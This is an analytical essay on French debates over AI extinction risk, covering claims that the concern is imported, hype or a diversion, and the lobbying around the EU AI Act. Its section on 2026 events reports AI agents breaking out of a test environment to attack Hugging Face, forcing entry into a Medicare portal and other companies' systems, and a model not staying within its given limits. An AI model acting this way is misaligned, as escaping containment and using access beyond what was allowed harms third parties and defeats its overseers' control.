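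This is much better evidence than a quotation in a speech, because these officials will help decide what companies have to test and which failures matter. But MLex published the piece as comment, and "links" could mean anything from having run an effective altruist organisation to having once held a fellowship funded by one. At least some of the hiring also has a less suspicious explanation. The Commission needed people who could test a model for dangerous behaviour, and effective altruist donors had been paying for that training for years when few others were.

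Bertuzzi writes only that the agenda "could influence" how the Office regulates AI companies. The Office's enforcement could show whether it has. If the Office pursued a company over missing tests for loss of control while leaving well-documented discrimination alone, the worry would look justified. Even then, officials would have a reason in the law itself to ask about control, because its preamble mentions AI systems that slip out of alignment with human intent. The member states, including France, approved that text. The Office is also in Brussels, so its recruitment is little evidence of who believes what in Paris.

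### French people who make the case

CeSIA says its aim is a culture of AI safety "at the French and European level". It began with ML4Good, an intensive training course that others have since repeated about a dozen times around the world. It also teaches at the École normale supérieure in Paris and in MVA, a master's programme in mathematics and machine learning, and it calls these the first accredited AI safety courses in France. The École normale has long trained the French elite, so a growing number of the people who hear AI safety dismissed as a Californian concern will have studied it in France.

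CeSIA's foreign ties are still easy to see. Its founders announced the centre in English on LessWrong, the rationalist community's discussion site, and told readers how to pronounce its name ("seez-ya"). But its newsletter is in French and deals with European law. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* attacks the Commission's plan to lighten the AI Act, objecting that AI providers would be judges in their own case because they could exempt their own systems from obligations. The title asks who benefits from simpler rules, much as Benoit's article in Blast asks who benefits from the fear of the end of the world. CeSIA and Benoit both suspect companies of using public debate to escape constraint, but they disagree about which side of the debate is helping the companies.

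CeSIA has also found a French institutional partner in the Paris Peace Forum, a non-profit that brings governments, companies and associations together every year. The two organisations' *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest Research* sought replies from public and philanthropic funders by 19 May 2026. Its argument begins with computer security. AI skill in the technical work of attacking systems had roughly doubled within a year, by the benchmarks it cites, and developers had documented cases of adversaries misusing their models. A funder can check both claims without taking a view on the long-term future. The claims support a narrower conclusion than extinction concern, because data theft and hospital shutdowns fall far short of human extinction.

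Maxime Fournes ran Pause IA in France before becoming chief executive of the international organisation, PauseAI, which has its legal seat in the Netherlands. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, he had worked as a machine-learning engineer, and while he led Pause IA, French publications ran about thirty articles on the group's protests. Several of his podcast appearances passed 100,000 views. PauseAI's choice of a French leader who made his name in French media suggests that France does not only receive such ideas from abroad.

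Fournes does address effective altruists in their own vocabulary. In an essay on the effective altruism forum, da Rui and Fournes call a civic movement a high-value and badly neglected way to reduce existential risk from AI. Neglect is one of the standard tests that effective altruists apply to a cause. But the essay also complains that people who worry about existential risk have not taken public mobilisation seriously, and it argues that governments are more likely to act if citizens push them. The French activist wants to rely on the public, and a critic who sees only a foreign creed in Pause IA will miss this disagreement over method.

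SaferAI, a French non-profit run by Siméon Campos, rates how AI companies manage risk and contributes to technical standards. Its method resembles safety engineering for aircraft or chemical plants, where engineers decide what level of risk is acceptable, measure the hazards, and require precautions that match them. Someone who rejects every forecast of extinction could still want to know whether a company has taken these steps. The approach helps answer the charge that the concern is foreign because it moves the discussion to procedures that a French inspector could examine, but it cannot show that extinction is likely.

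The counter-report *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France") is part of a French dispute. Its title plays on that of the government AI commission's March 2024 report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France").

### The scientists do not divide by nationality

Yoshua Bengio, who was born in Paris and made his career in Montreal, is the most prominent French-born scientist to warn of extinction. Bengio (2025) announced in French that he was starting LoiZéro, a non-profit research organisation that would put safety first. He also chaired the international scientific assessment published in French as Bengio's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025). Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD appointed its advisory panel, and France sent Guillaume Avrin, from its national coordination for AI. A French official therefore took part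 in examining the evidence, alongside Chinese, Chilean and Brazilian as well as American scientists, though this doesn't mean that he or his government expects extinction.

Bengio left France as a child, so his birthplace arguably proves little. But Joseph Sifakis signed the May 2023 statement after decades of research in Grenoble. He won his Turing Award for methods of checking that computer systems behave as their designers intend, which is close to the question that extinction concern raises about AI. A critic may think Sifakis was wrong to sign, but he probably did not get the idea that programs can behave in unwanted ways from Silicon Valley.

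Yann LeCun's career makes the national reading even harder to defend. He grew up near Paris and is the best-known French sceptic of AI extinction risk. In 2023 he dismissed the danger while working for Meta, and Bengio warned of it from a Canadian university. Anyone who discounts Bengio's view because of its American connections would have to discount LeCun's at least as much.

The French state has also begun to build its own capacity to assess AI risks. ActuIA, a French trade publication, notes that the national cybersecurity agency helped to create INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure. If its engineers tested a model and found out whether it resisted correction, French ministers would no longer have to rely on American companies that warn of the risk or American critics who dismiss it. The institute also works on more ordinary failures, and its existence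 doesn't commit France to sharing the concern about extinction.

### The criticism came from abroad too

Protais's article relies on English-speaking sources, as does L'ADN's later article on Silicon Valley's antihumanism. She draws on the Washington Post for the beliefs of Stanford students, Wired for OpenAI's hiring and Politico for the British government. Her account of what longtermists want comes from an interview with Émile Torres, an American philosopher. Two of the three researchers she cites as sceptics, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, work in the United States and publish in English.

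The French news agency AFP also drew on an interview with Torres for *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, a story from Paris that ran in Hürriyet Daily News. Torres says in it that longtermism rests on the kind of principles people once used to justify mass murder. The story also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to a Twitter user who asked how many people could die to stop a dangerous AI. He answered that enough must survive "to form a viable reproductive population". The remark is chilling and deserved the attention it got. A French agency was passing one American's criticism of another to newspaper readers in Turkey, which suggests how international both sides of the argument have become.

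Bertuzzi describes a dispute in Brussels between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about bias and rights. That dispute also took shape largely among English-speaking researchers, so its origin gives a French minister no reason to prefer either side.

Some French criticism does have local roots. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Sadin were publishing before Torres and Gebru coined their label. *Pour résister à l’IA et son monde !* (2025), the manifesto of Hiatus, a coalition of French civil-society groups, attacks the subordination of public policy to the technology industry and the human and environmental costs of AI. Its signatories want to resist the mass deployment of AI for reasons that don't depend on a theory of longtermism.

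### Three meanings of "imported"

An idea can be called foreign because it originated abroad, because its funding comes from abroad, or because its current support does. French critics tend to shift between these meanings. Asking what would happen to the concern in France without the foreign contribution helps distinguish them.

The evidence supports the claim that the concern is foreign to France in origin, although Britain matters as much as California. If Turing, Good, Bostrom and the Oxford philosophers had never written, people in Paris might still be discussing misaligned AI in 2026, because engineers everywhere see programs misbehave, though probably not in these terms.

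If foreign donors stopped paying, some of the French groups' activities might shrink, as CeSIA's appeal on Manifund and PauseAI's payments to national chapters suggest. The courses at the École normale could carry on if the school wanted them. The claim is partly right about funding, but it tends to imply that American AI companies are paying French campaigners to frighten people, and none of the money traced above shows that. Foreign charity can make a small group more prominent than it would otherwise be, which is a reasonable worry.

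Whether the concern is foreign depends most on what supports it in France today, because the foreign-origin claim is that it has no independent base there. Sifakis's judgement does not depend on effective altruist organisations, and neither would any result INESIA obtained in its own tests. CeSIA and Pause IA are less independent, since they share forums and methods with the English-speaking movement. They add little support when they repeat its forecasts, but a new measurement or argument from them would count.

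The French public is less dismissive of AI risk than many of the critics are. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports a survey in which 75 per cent of respondents feared a loss of control over some AI systems and 78 per cent worried that AI could help to design chemical or biological weapons. Nearly eight in ten favoured international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights. CeSIA has an interest in these results, and people readily say they are worried when read a list of dangers. Fear of losing control is also different from fear of extinction, because a person can fear losing control of a trading program or a driverless lorry without thinking that humanity will die out. But support for international limits on dangerous AI extends well beyond the few French people who have heard of longtermism.

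## The charge that warnings are hype and diversion

On 20 February 2026, during the AI summit in New Delhi, Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Arthur Mensch, the CEO of Mistral AI, about warnings from two American competitors. "These are mostly distraction tactics," he answered, according to the English-language report *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Sam Altman had told the summit that "true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away, and that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to deal with it. Dario Amodei had published a long essay in January about AI systems that escape control or help someone build a biological weapon.

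The head of Mistral said that extreme risks were "still science fiction" and that the speeches about them were carefully planned diversions. The near-term danger he saw was that a few American assistants, such as ChatGPT and Grok, would influence how large numbers of people think and vote. He added that the owners of these tools are the same people who talk about extreme risks.

That overlap gives Altman and Amodei a motive, but Mensch offered no evidence of a plan. The owners of a technology are also the people most likely to notice problems with it early. Amodei's essay, which ran to 19,000 words according to Ta Nea's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα καθορίζει τον τρόπο που ψηφίζουμε* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, also warned that AI could put millions of people out of work. Someone trying to distract the public from ordinary harms would be unlikely to mention unemployment.

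Mensch's own warning is open to the same suspicion. Calling chatbots potential instruments of thought control implies that they are extraordinarily powerful, and it directs concern at products that compete with his. Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reported that he also told the summit that countries must own and control their AI systems, a position that gives them a good reason to buy from Mistral. He may still be right about elections, since a commercial interest doesn't refute his warning any more than it refutes Amodei's. The accusation also doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, who has no AI company to promote. The French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) billed him and Mensch together for *AI and Systemic Risks*, a public dialogue on how to anticipate such dangers.

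### Critics who put present harms first

Many French critics agree with Mensch that present dangers deserve more attention, but some of them count his company, Mistral, among the dangers. *AI Action Summit* (2025), an account of the Paris summit by the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net, describes a rush to put AI into health care, the army, schools and the employment service, with Mistral at the centre of most of the deals. One harm it cites is in Marseille, where the spread of data centres has delayed the electrification of the docks, so cruise ships in port still blow fumes over the Saint-Antoine district.

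The association also launched the Hiatus coalition. Its manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World*, criticises the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, discrimination and the deskilling of jobs. Hiatus' *AI against human, social and environmental rights* (2025) lists the first signatories, who include the president of the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (a human rights league), the general secretary of a large teachers' union and the spokesman of Attac, which campaigns against the power of finance. More than twenty member organisations made their case in Le Monde's *L'intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025).

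These associations' manifesto does not support Mensch's charge, because it never mentions extinction. According to the manifesto, politicians use geopolitical competition to silence critics, claiming that Europe must keep up with the United States and China. If Hiatus is right, French ministers neglect present harms because they want to win a race, and they could neglect those harms for that reason without having heard of extinction risk.

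Amnesty International France (2025) also lists what it calls proven risks, among them automated public services, algorithms that spread toxic content, and autonomous weapons. It blames American technology giants for pushing to work outside any control. Amnesty is objecting to companies that resist rules, whereas Mensch was objecting to company heads who ask for an international agency. Both complaints can be fair, since a company may want one rule and oppose another.

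French philosophy contains an older idea of diversion, which concerns responsibility rather than timescales. La Vie des idées (2025) recalls that Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of science who died in 1995, objected to expressions such as "artificial brain" and "artificial intelligence". He thought scientists had coined them as useful models and advertisers had turned them into propaganda that hides human decision-makers behind an anonymous machine. Durano makes much the same complaint about setting AI against humanity. People who fear extinction could act on this complaint without changing their views, by always asking which company built a system and who approved its release.

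By autumn 2026 some French writers were using the language of apocalypse to describe present harms. Fourquet and Cattan (2026), in *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?*, see the real danger in what AI does to democracies. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026) lists five ways AI might end humanity, including runaway goals, biological weapons and nuclear war. It suggests that the most credible danger may be unemployment, disinformation and social division. The list includes these present harms as one route to disaster, so a reader doesn't have to choose between them and extinction risk.

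### What each argument has to prove

The hype argument concerns money:

1. Executives say that their products might end humanity.
2. Investors and customers take this as a sign of power, and pay more.
3. The executives would stop saying it if it did not pay.

This argument would be stronger if a company used extinction as a selling point in an investor presentation, or if valuations rose after each warning. It would be weaker if executives kept warning even when it cost them money, or if the companies with the most to gain from AI spending avoided the subject.

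The diversion argument concerns attention:

1. Talk of extinction occupies the public and politicians.
2. Attention is limited, so present harms get less of it than they otherwise would.

Mensch adds that the speakers intend to divert attention, which is harder to prove than the diversion itself. Evidence of diversion could include readers who care less about discrimination after reading an article about extinction, or a regulator that moved its inspectors from discrimination to extinction risk.

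The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. To impress investors, an executive has to convince them that the machine will soon be very powerful. But legislators read the same news, and those who believe that a product might kill everyone have a strong reason to stop its sale. Hype works best if the danger sounds close, which undermines a diversion that depends on it sounding distant and vague. An executive could try to do both by taking a different tone with each audience, but that would be a risky way to avoid regulation.

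Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for AlgorithmWatch, gives a fuller version of the diversion argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* than any French text discussed here. He recalls that American tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives do the opposite and flood the debate with dangers that nobody has yet observed. American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen was warning of extinction and, seconds later, praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

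This is decent evidence that the subject reached the top of politics quickly, but weaker evidence of a strategy. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that called for people to stop talking about AI doomsday, also says the subject had reached the White House and Downing Street before the Bletchley summit. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret meeting unlikely, and supposes that executives saw the power of the story and pushed ahead. He also notes that even the nuclear industry, with its experience of catastrophe, always played down its risks, and he takes this as a sign of how new the trick is. But if frightening people about your own product were good business, some industry would probably have discovered it before 2023. The novelty could equally mean that some AI executives are afraid.

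### Did extinction talk cause the neglect?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), seven philosophers and ethicists mostly in Belgium, analyze the diversion argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They identify four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: it brings in hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about the future. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

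Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to 25.2 billion dollars, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that warnings about extinction caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings, since people who saw what it could do either wanted to invest or began to worry. To show that the warnings drew investment, a critic would need evidence such as investors who changed their minds after the May 2023 statement. Even if the warnings did attract money, some of it could pay for work on bias or privacy.

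On legislation, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes and similar present harms but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. In these cases, concern about future risks did not prevent action on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on the British summit of 2023. They admit that it emphasised existential risk, but say one should expect this of an international meeting, just as a climate summit deals with warming before lost habitats. Critics will answer that this priority is what they object to, because heads of government meet about AI for only a few days every year or so, and discussing loss of control leaves less time for automated welfare decisions. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that there could be some trade-offs.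 For example, removing bias from training data might be a priority for someone worried about present systems but nearly useless to someone worried about superintelligence.

Their examples come mostly from the United States and Britain, and they don't examine any French law or budget. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers who discount Mensch's view because of his interests have reason to discount Uuk's a little too, although anyone can check what Newsom signed.

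### What happens when people read about extinction

The diversion argument's claim about ordinary readers is easier to test, because researchers can show people frightening headlines and then ask what they think. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that did this with 10,800 participants, none of them French. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

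The two political scientists at the University of Zurich divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be.

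People who read the headlines about existential threats then thought AI more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The diversion argument depends on how the same readers then rated immediate harms.

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
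| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some p-values will be low by chance, so the adjusted figures account for the number of tests.

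If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the changes would be negative. Six of the seven are positive, and the only one that is clearly statistically significant is an increase. The exception came in the second experiment, where readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms nearly half a point lower out of ten, a result that narrowly missed the significance threshold. The same result in the third, larger experiment would have given the diversion argument some support, but the difference there was small and positive.

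Regardless of what they had read, participants also worried more about immediate harms than about extinction, at least when judging what AI could do and was likely to do. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

However, reading five headlines in one sitting might not have the same effect as seeing three years of front pages. People can also rate both extinction and job losses ten out of ten, whereas a minister with one slot in the parliamentary calendar has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise chatbots, also concludes that the experiments count against the idea that warnings simply distract individuals, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.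 Mensch could still argue that warnings divert these resources, which nobody has tested in a comparable way for France. Such a test would mean following a ministry's budget and staff over several years.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to take extinction seriously, report that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits the Zurich results. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, extinction is a poor subject for holding the public's attention, whether the aim is to warn people or to distract them.

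### Hype and the events of 2026

Until 2026, executives who warned of extinction had mostly done no more than sign a statement. A warning is better evidence of sincerity when it requires a sacrifice from the speaker, because someone interested only in publicity would choose one that didn't. The incidents and resignations of 2026 make it possible to examine the hype argument by considering what speakers sacrificed.

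How the incidents came to light bears on the charge of hype. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. An October article in Causeur says the engineers learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told them, though the passage confuses OpenAI with Anthropic. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting figures on Australian health spending had forced its way into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Senioractu, a French news site for older readers, notes that OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May, and Senioractu says Google admitted it only in mid-September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

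If dangerous products were good advertising, companies would have had reason to publicise the incidents in May. Google, OpenAI and their competitors seem instead to have treated them as embarrassments. Some executives may promote the general idea that AI is dangerous while hiding particular failures. But investors would then be reacting to something vaguer than evidence of danger, and anyone making the hype argument would have to explain why vague claims of danger attract investors when companies need to hide concrete examples.

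Jacob Coxon's resignation fits the hype argument even less well. Senioractu describes him as a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician who won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to NDTV, he left Anthropic before his equity had vested. Causeur reports that the company hopes to float on the stock market in November at a value of two trillion dollars, so leaving when he did was expensive. He also accused his former employers of irresponsibility, which is poor marketing for the company. This is good evidence that Coxon means what he says, but it does not show that he is right about the ten per cent, since people have made greater sacrifices for false beliefs.

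Four days after Coxon's announcement, by Causeur's count, Dario Amodei called for a collective agreement to slow development, and Altman and Elon Musk approved. Amodei gave up less than Coxon had, because a promise to slow down if everybody else does requires nothing until everybody else agrees. Causeur suggests that the executives have two motives besides fear for humanity. First, they don't want to carry the responsibility alone, and each needs the others to stop as well, or the most reckless will take the market. Second, they need to keep their investors, because they have borrowed heavily and have yet to make a profit. In Causeur's paraphrase, the executives are telling shareholders that the products are ever more powerful and that the people in charge are responsible.

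This hype argument is better than the usual one because it only requires investors to believe that the technology is powerful and that this particular company can handle it, not to enjoy the thought of extinction. It also implies that even a pause might be good for business.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain as publicity alone. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the model's public release, planned for October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. Days earlier, the Associated Press had reported that OpenAI was pausing the training of its latest models. Weeks without training and the lost sales of a flagship product are real losses in a market where a competitor can take the lead within a month.

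A sceptic still has two replies. The first is that OpenAI ran the Astra tests itself, so outsiders have only its word for what the model did. In 2019 the company also cited possible misuse when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than any current chatbot, and then released it about nine months later. The second is that a company has ordinary reasons to withhold a product that acts outside its instructions. After Hugging Face and the Australian portal, OpenAI could expect lawsuits if a customer's copy attacked someone. The decision would then be sincere, but it would show fear of hacking and its legal costs rather than fear of extinction.

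The planned stock market listings will offer a better test of this charge than public speeches. A company that sells shares in the United States has to describe its main risks in a prospectus, and investors can sue if the document is misleading. If Anthropic warns governments about loss of control but omits that risk from its prospectus, the suspicion of hype will look justified. A warning that also appears in the prospectus would be harder to dismiss as hype, because lawyers would have approved it as a risk disclosure to the same investors it was supposedly meant to excite.

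A financial interest in AI does not lead everyone to raise the alarm, either. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips account for much of the spending on AI, so he has as much to gain from hype as anyone. Yet he calls the idea that AI could end humanity a total absurdity, as the French site Developpez reports in *L'idée que l'IA pourrait mettre fin à l'humanité est une absurdité totale*. Mensch also sells AI and dismisses the danger. Anyone who attributes Altman's warnings to profit should also explain why Huang doesn't issue them.

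American politics in September 2026 offered evidence against the charge of diversion. Causeur recounts that the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a leading Trumpist, both joined an event in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly, within days of Amodei's appeal. Speakers there denounced the excessive power of technology bosses and demanded stricter government control. The critics in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) had warned that stories of a superintelligent takeover draw attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power, but in Washington that month the fear of AI gave people an occasion to discuss that concentration.

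### How French writers responded

The events did not change many minds in the French press. Atlantico treated extinction as an open question on 10 September, the day after Coxon's resignation, and asked whether AI could become autonomous enough to escape human control. Its five contributors included Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon turned entrepreneur who writes about technology, the economist Julien Pillot and the engineer Vincent Susplugas. Clément Pouré, writing for NVO on 1 October, was not persuaded by the events.

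Causeur changed its tone more than its conclusion. In August it printed Andrew Orlowski's mockery of effective altruism. Its October article takes the incidents seriously and accepts that a superintelligence could conceivably emerge one day without anyone's knowledge and against humanity's will, but says we are far from this. According to the article, the agents had no will of their own. They used every possible means to reach their goals because engineers had trained them to, and lax security let them out.

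Causeur's argument is a sound answer to headlines about rebellious robots, but an odd answer to concern about extinction. It is very nearly the argument for that concern, which never depended on a machine having a will of its own. The disagreement is over "lax security". The agents' habits would matter less if engineers could always contain them, but they matter a great deal if agents get better at escaping faster than engineers get better at containing them. Causeur gives no reason to expect that the engineers will stay ahead.

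Causeur concludes that, for now, the risks of misuse and escape both come down to human malice or negligence. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a more general version of this argument, which holds that human failings cause the danger, so we should work on those failings and need not focus much on AI takeover scenarios. They reply that one can trace any technological accident to somebody's mistake, but that this gives no guidance until one knows which mistakes matter. Finding out which negligence would let a powerful system escape requires studying how such a system might escape.

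The columnist in Senioractu, writing on 6 October, comes closest to changing his mind. He says that Coxon knows the subject better than most commentators, himself included. He lists the year's incidents, including an Anthropic model that continued an attack after working out that its target was probably a real company. Because of these incidents, he writes, talk of a risk to humanity no longer belongs only to cranks who love science fiction. He suggests that an AI told to protect living things might look at the 73 per cent average decline in monitored wildlife populations since 1970 and conclude, without any hatred, that people are the problem.

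Coxon expects this danger before 2030. The columnist still thinks it is decades away, and he suspects Coxon of mistaking a distant threat for the nearest one. Both accept that it could happen and disagree only about when, which leaves little of the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch. The columnist says decades because AI systems do not yet have the autonomy they would need, but most of the incidents he has just listed involve systems that acted with more autonomy than their makers had intended.

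## The charge of regulatory capture, tested on the AI Act negotiations

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that rival companies calling for AI to be policed "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". In his view, these companies thought governments could trust nobody else to develop AI safely, which he found "incredibly arrogant", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. On 29 October, in a post on X that DailyAI reproduces, he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting a regulatory capture of the AI industry.

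LeCun made a different complaint about Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, whom he was answering. He said that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers welcomed them because they stopped legal sellers from competing. Capture is possible even if most of the people warning about the danger are sincere, so evidence of their sincerity would undermine the charge of hype but not necessarily the charge of capture.

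LeCun feared that if regulation put an end to open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control "people's entire digital diet". His employer, Meta, had a stake in this because it published the weights of its Llama models. OpenAI kept its models on its own servers, where it could cut off users who misbehaved. Meta could have paid for any licence, but a law that held developers responsible for what others did with a published model would have hurt it more than OpenAI.

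The French government's AI commission made a milder version of the charge in March 2024, when it suggested that others were using existential risk to justify barriers to entry. Its members included LeCun, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, and Cédric O, Mistral's public affairs adviser, so the commission's report is not independent support for LeCun's accusation.

### How capture is supposed to work

The argument has four steps:

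1. Leading firms tell lawmakers that advanced AI is extremely dangerous.
2. Lawmakers respond with licences or costly duties for anyone who builds it.
3. The leading firms can bear the cost, but newcomers and developers of open-weight models cannot.
4. Competition shrinks, and the leading firms gain.

When LeCun spoke, there was evidence for the first two steps. In May 2023, Altman had asked the United States Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

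The third step is mostly arithmetic. If compliance cost every developer one million euros a year, a company with a billion euros in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, and a company with two million would pay half. OpenAI can also withdraw a model in an afternoon if a regulator orders it to, while an open-weight developer can't do so however much it spends, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

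This step fails, however, if the duties begin only at a size that no small company reaches, because the cost then falls on the leaders. Which companies pay depends on the text of the law.

If extinction warnings are a way to obtain strict rules, as the capture argument holds, the companies that issue them should also ask for strict rules in private. Proving capture also requires evidence that a company's influence changed the law, because legislators may have had their own reasons for writing a law the company liked. The European AI Act is a good test case because watchdogs have documented the lobbying and some of the people involved have since testified under oath.

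### What the European Parliament wanted

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties for systems that sort job applicants, for example. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme, since the same model can sort job applicants and write poems. By December 2022, the member states had added a section on general-purpose AI to their common position. Parliament went further on 14 June 2023 and proposed binding duties for the developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that others build on.

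Under those duties, as Social Europe summarises them, developers would have to show that they had done everything possible to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check the quality of their training data to guard against bias, and lower the environmental impact of data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity and water. These rules address present harms close to those that La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France want governments to address, so a government that opposed the duties was not resisting a law about extinction.

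Companies mobilised quickly. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, found that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in a single day (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). In Social Europe, the group put the corporate share of meetings with members of the European Parliament at 66 per cent, up from 56 per cent over the previous four years. These figures measure access but don't show what anyone asked for, and some of the companies at those meetings presumably wanted to buy AI rather than sell it.

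European companies lobbied as well. In June 2023, 150 of them signed an open letter warning that the Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". Cédric O initiated the letter with the chairman of Airbus and a partner in a venture capital fund.

### The joint paper of November 2023

By the autumn, negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the member states had provisionally agreed to regulate AI models in tiers. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that the most powerful models would face stricter controls on their data and risks. France, Germany and Italy then asked the Spanish presidency, which was negotiating for the member states, to change course. Brussels Signal (2023) reports that Parliament's officials walked out in protest.

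In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a paper of about two pages, Italy, France and Germany said the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, the known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and didn't correct the problems.

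"Mandatory" applies mainly to publishing the card, so a developer that reported its model was biased and easy to misuse would still have complied.

The paper mentions neither extinction nor regulatory capture. Whatever French ministers thought of Silicon Valley's fears, in this paper they opposed the rules on ordinary economic grounds. They cited competition and the burden on companies, and said they wanted European firms to carry the continent's values into the global race.

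The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", which is odd if they were worried about capture. A second tier for the largest models would have put the heaviest duties on American companies and spared Mistral. According to Brussels Signal, they were concerned that customers might trust the exempt European companies less and buy less from them. Euronews' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, describes commitments that would bind both small and large providers. So the governments thought that a reputation for following rules could help a small company sell, a benefit that LeCun's argument leaves out.

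Regulating only uses would not necessarily protect small companies either. A start-up in Lyon might build a recruitment tool on another company's model. The Act makes the start-up responsible for discrimination, but the start-up can't inspect the training data. If the developer has no duty to test for bias or share what it knows, the start-up has to do more of that work with less money and information. Duties on developers may therefore help the many small companies that buy models, though they may also hurt the few that build them.

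Opposition to the paper came partly from people whom LeCun had accused of helping the lobbyists. Fourteen AI specialists defended ambitious rules in *Le Monde* that month, including Bengio, the French roboticist Raja Chatila and Nicolas Miailhe, a French founder of AI policy organisations. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe et al., 2023) argued that backing down would weaken Europe's historic position.

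Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, was also unimpressed. According to HyScaler, he told start-ups and investors in Marseille in late November that Mistral was lobbying, as companies do, and he put it in the same category as the American giants. Breton came from French industry himself, having run France Télécom and Atos.

### What the law finally required

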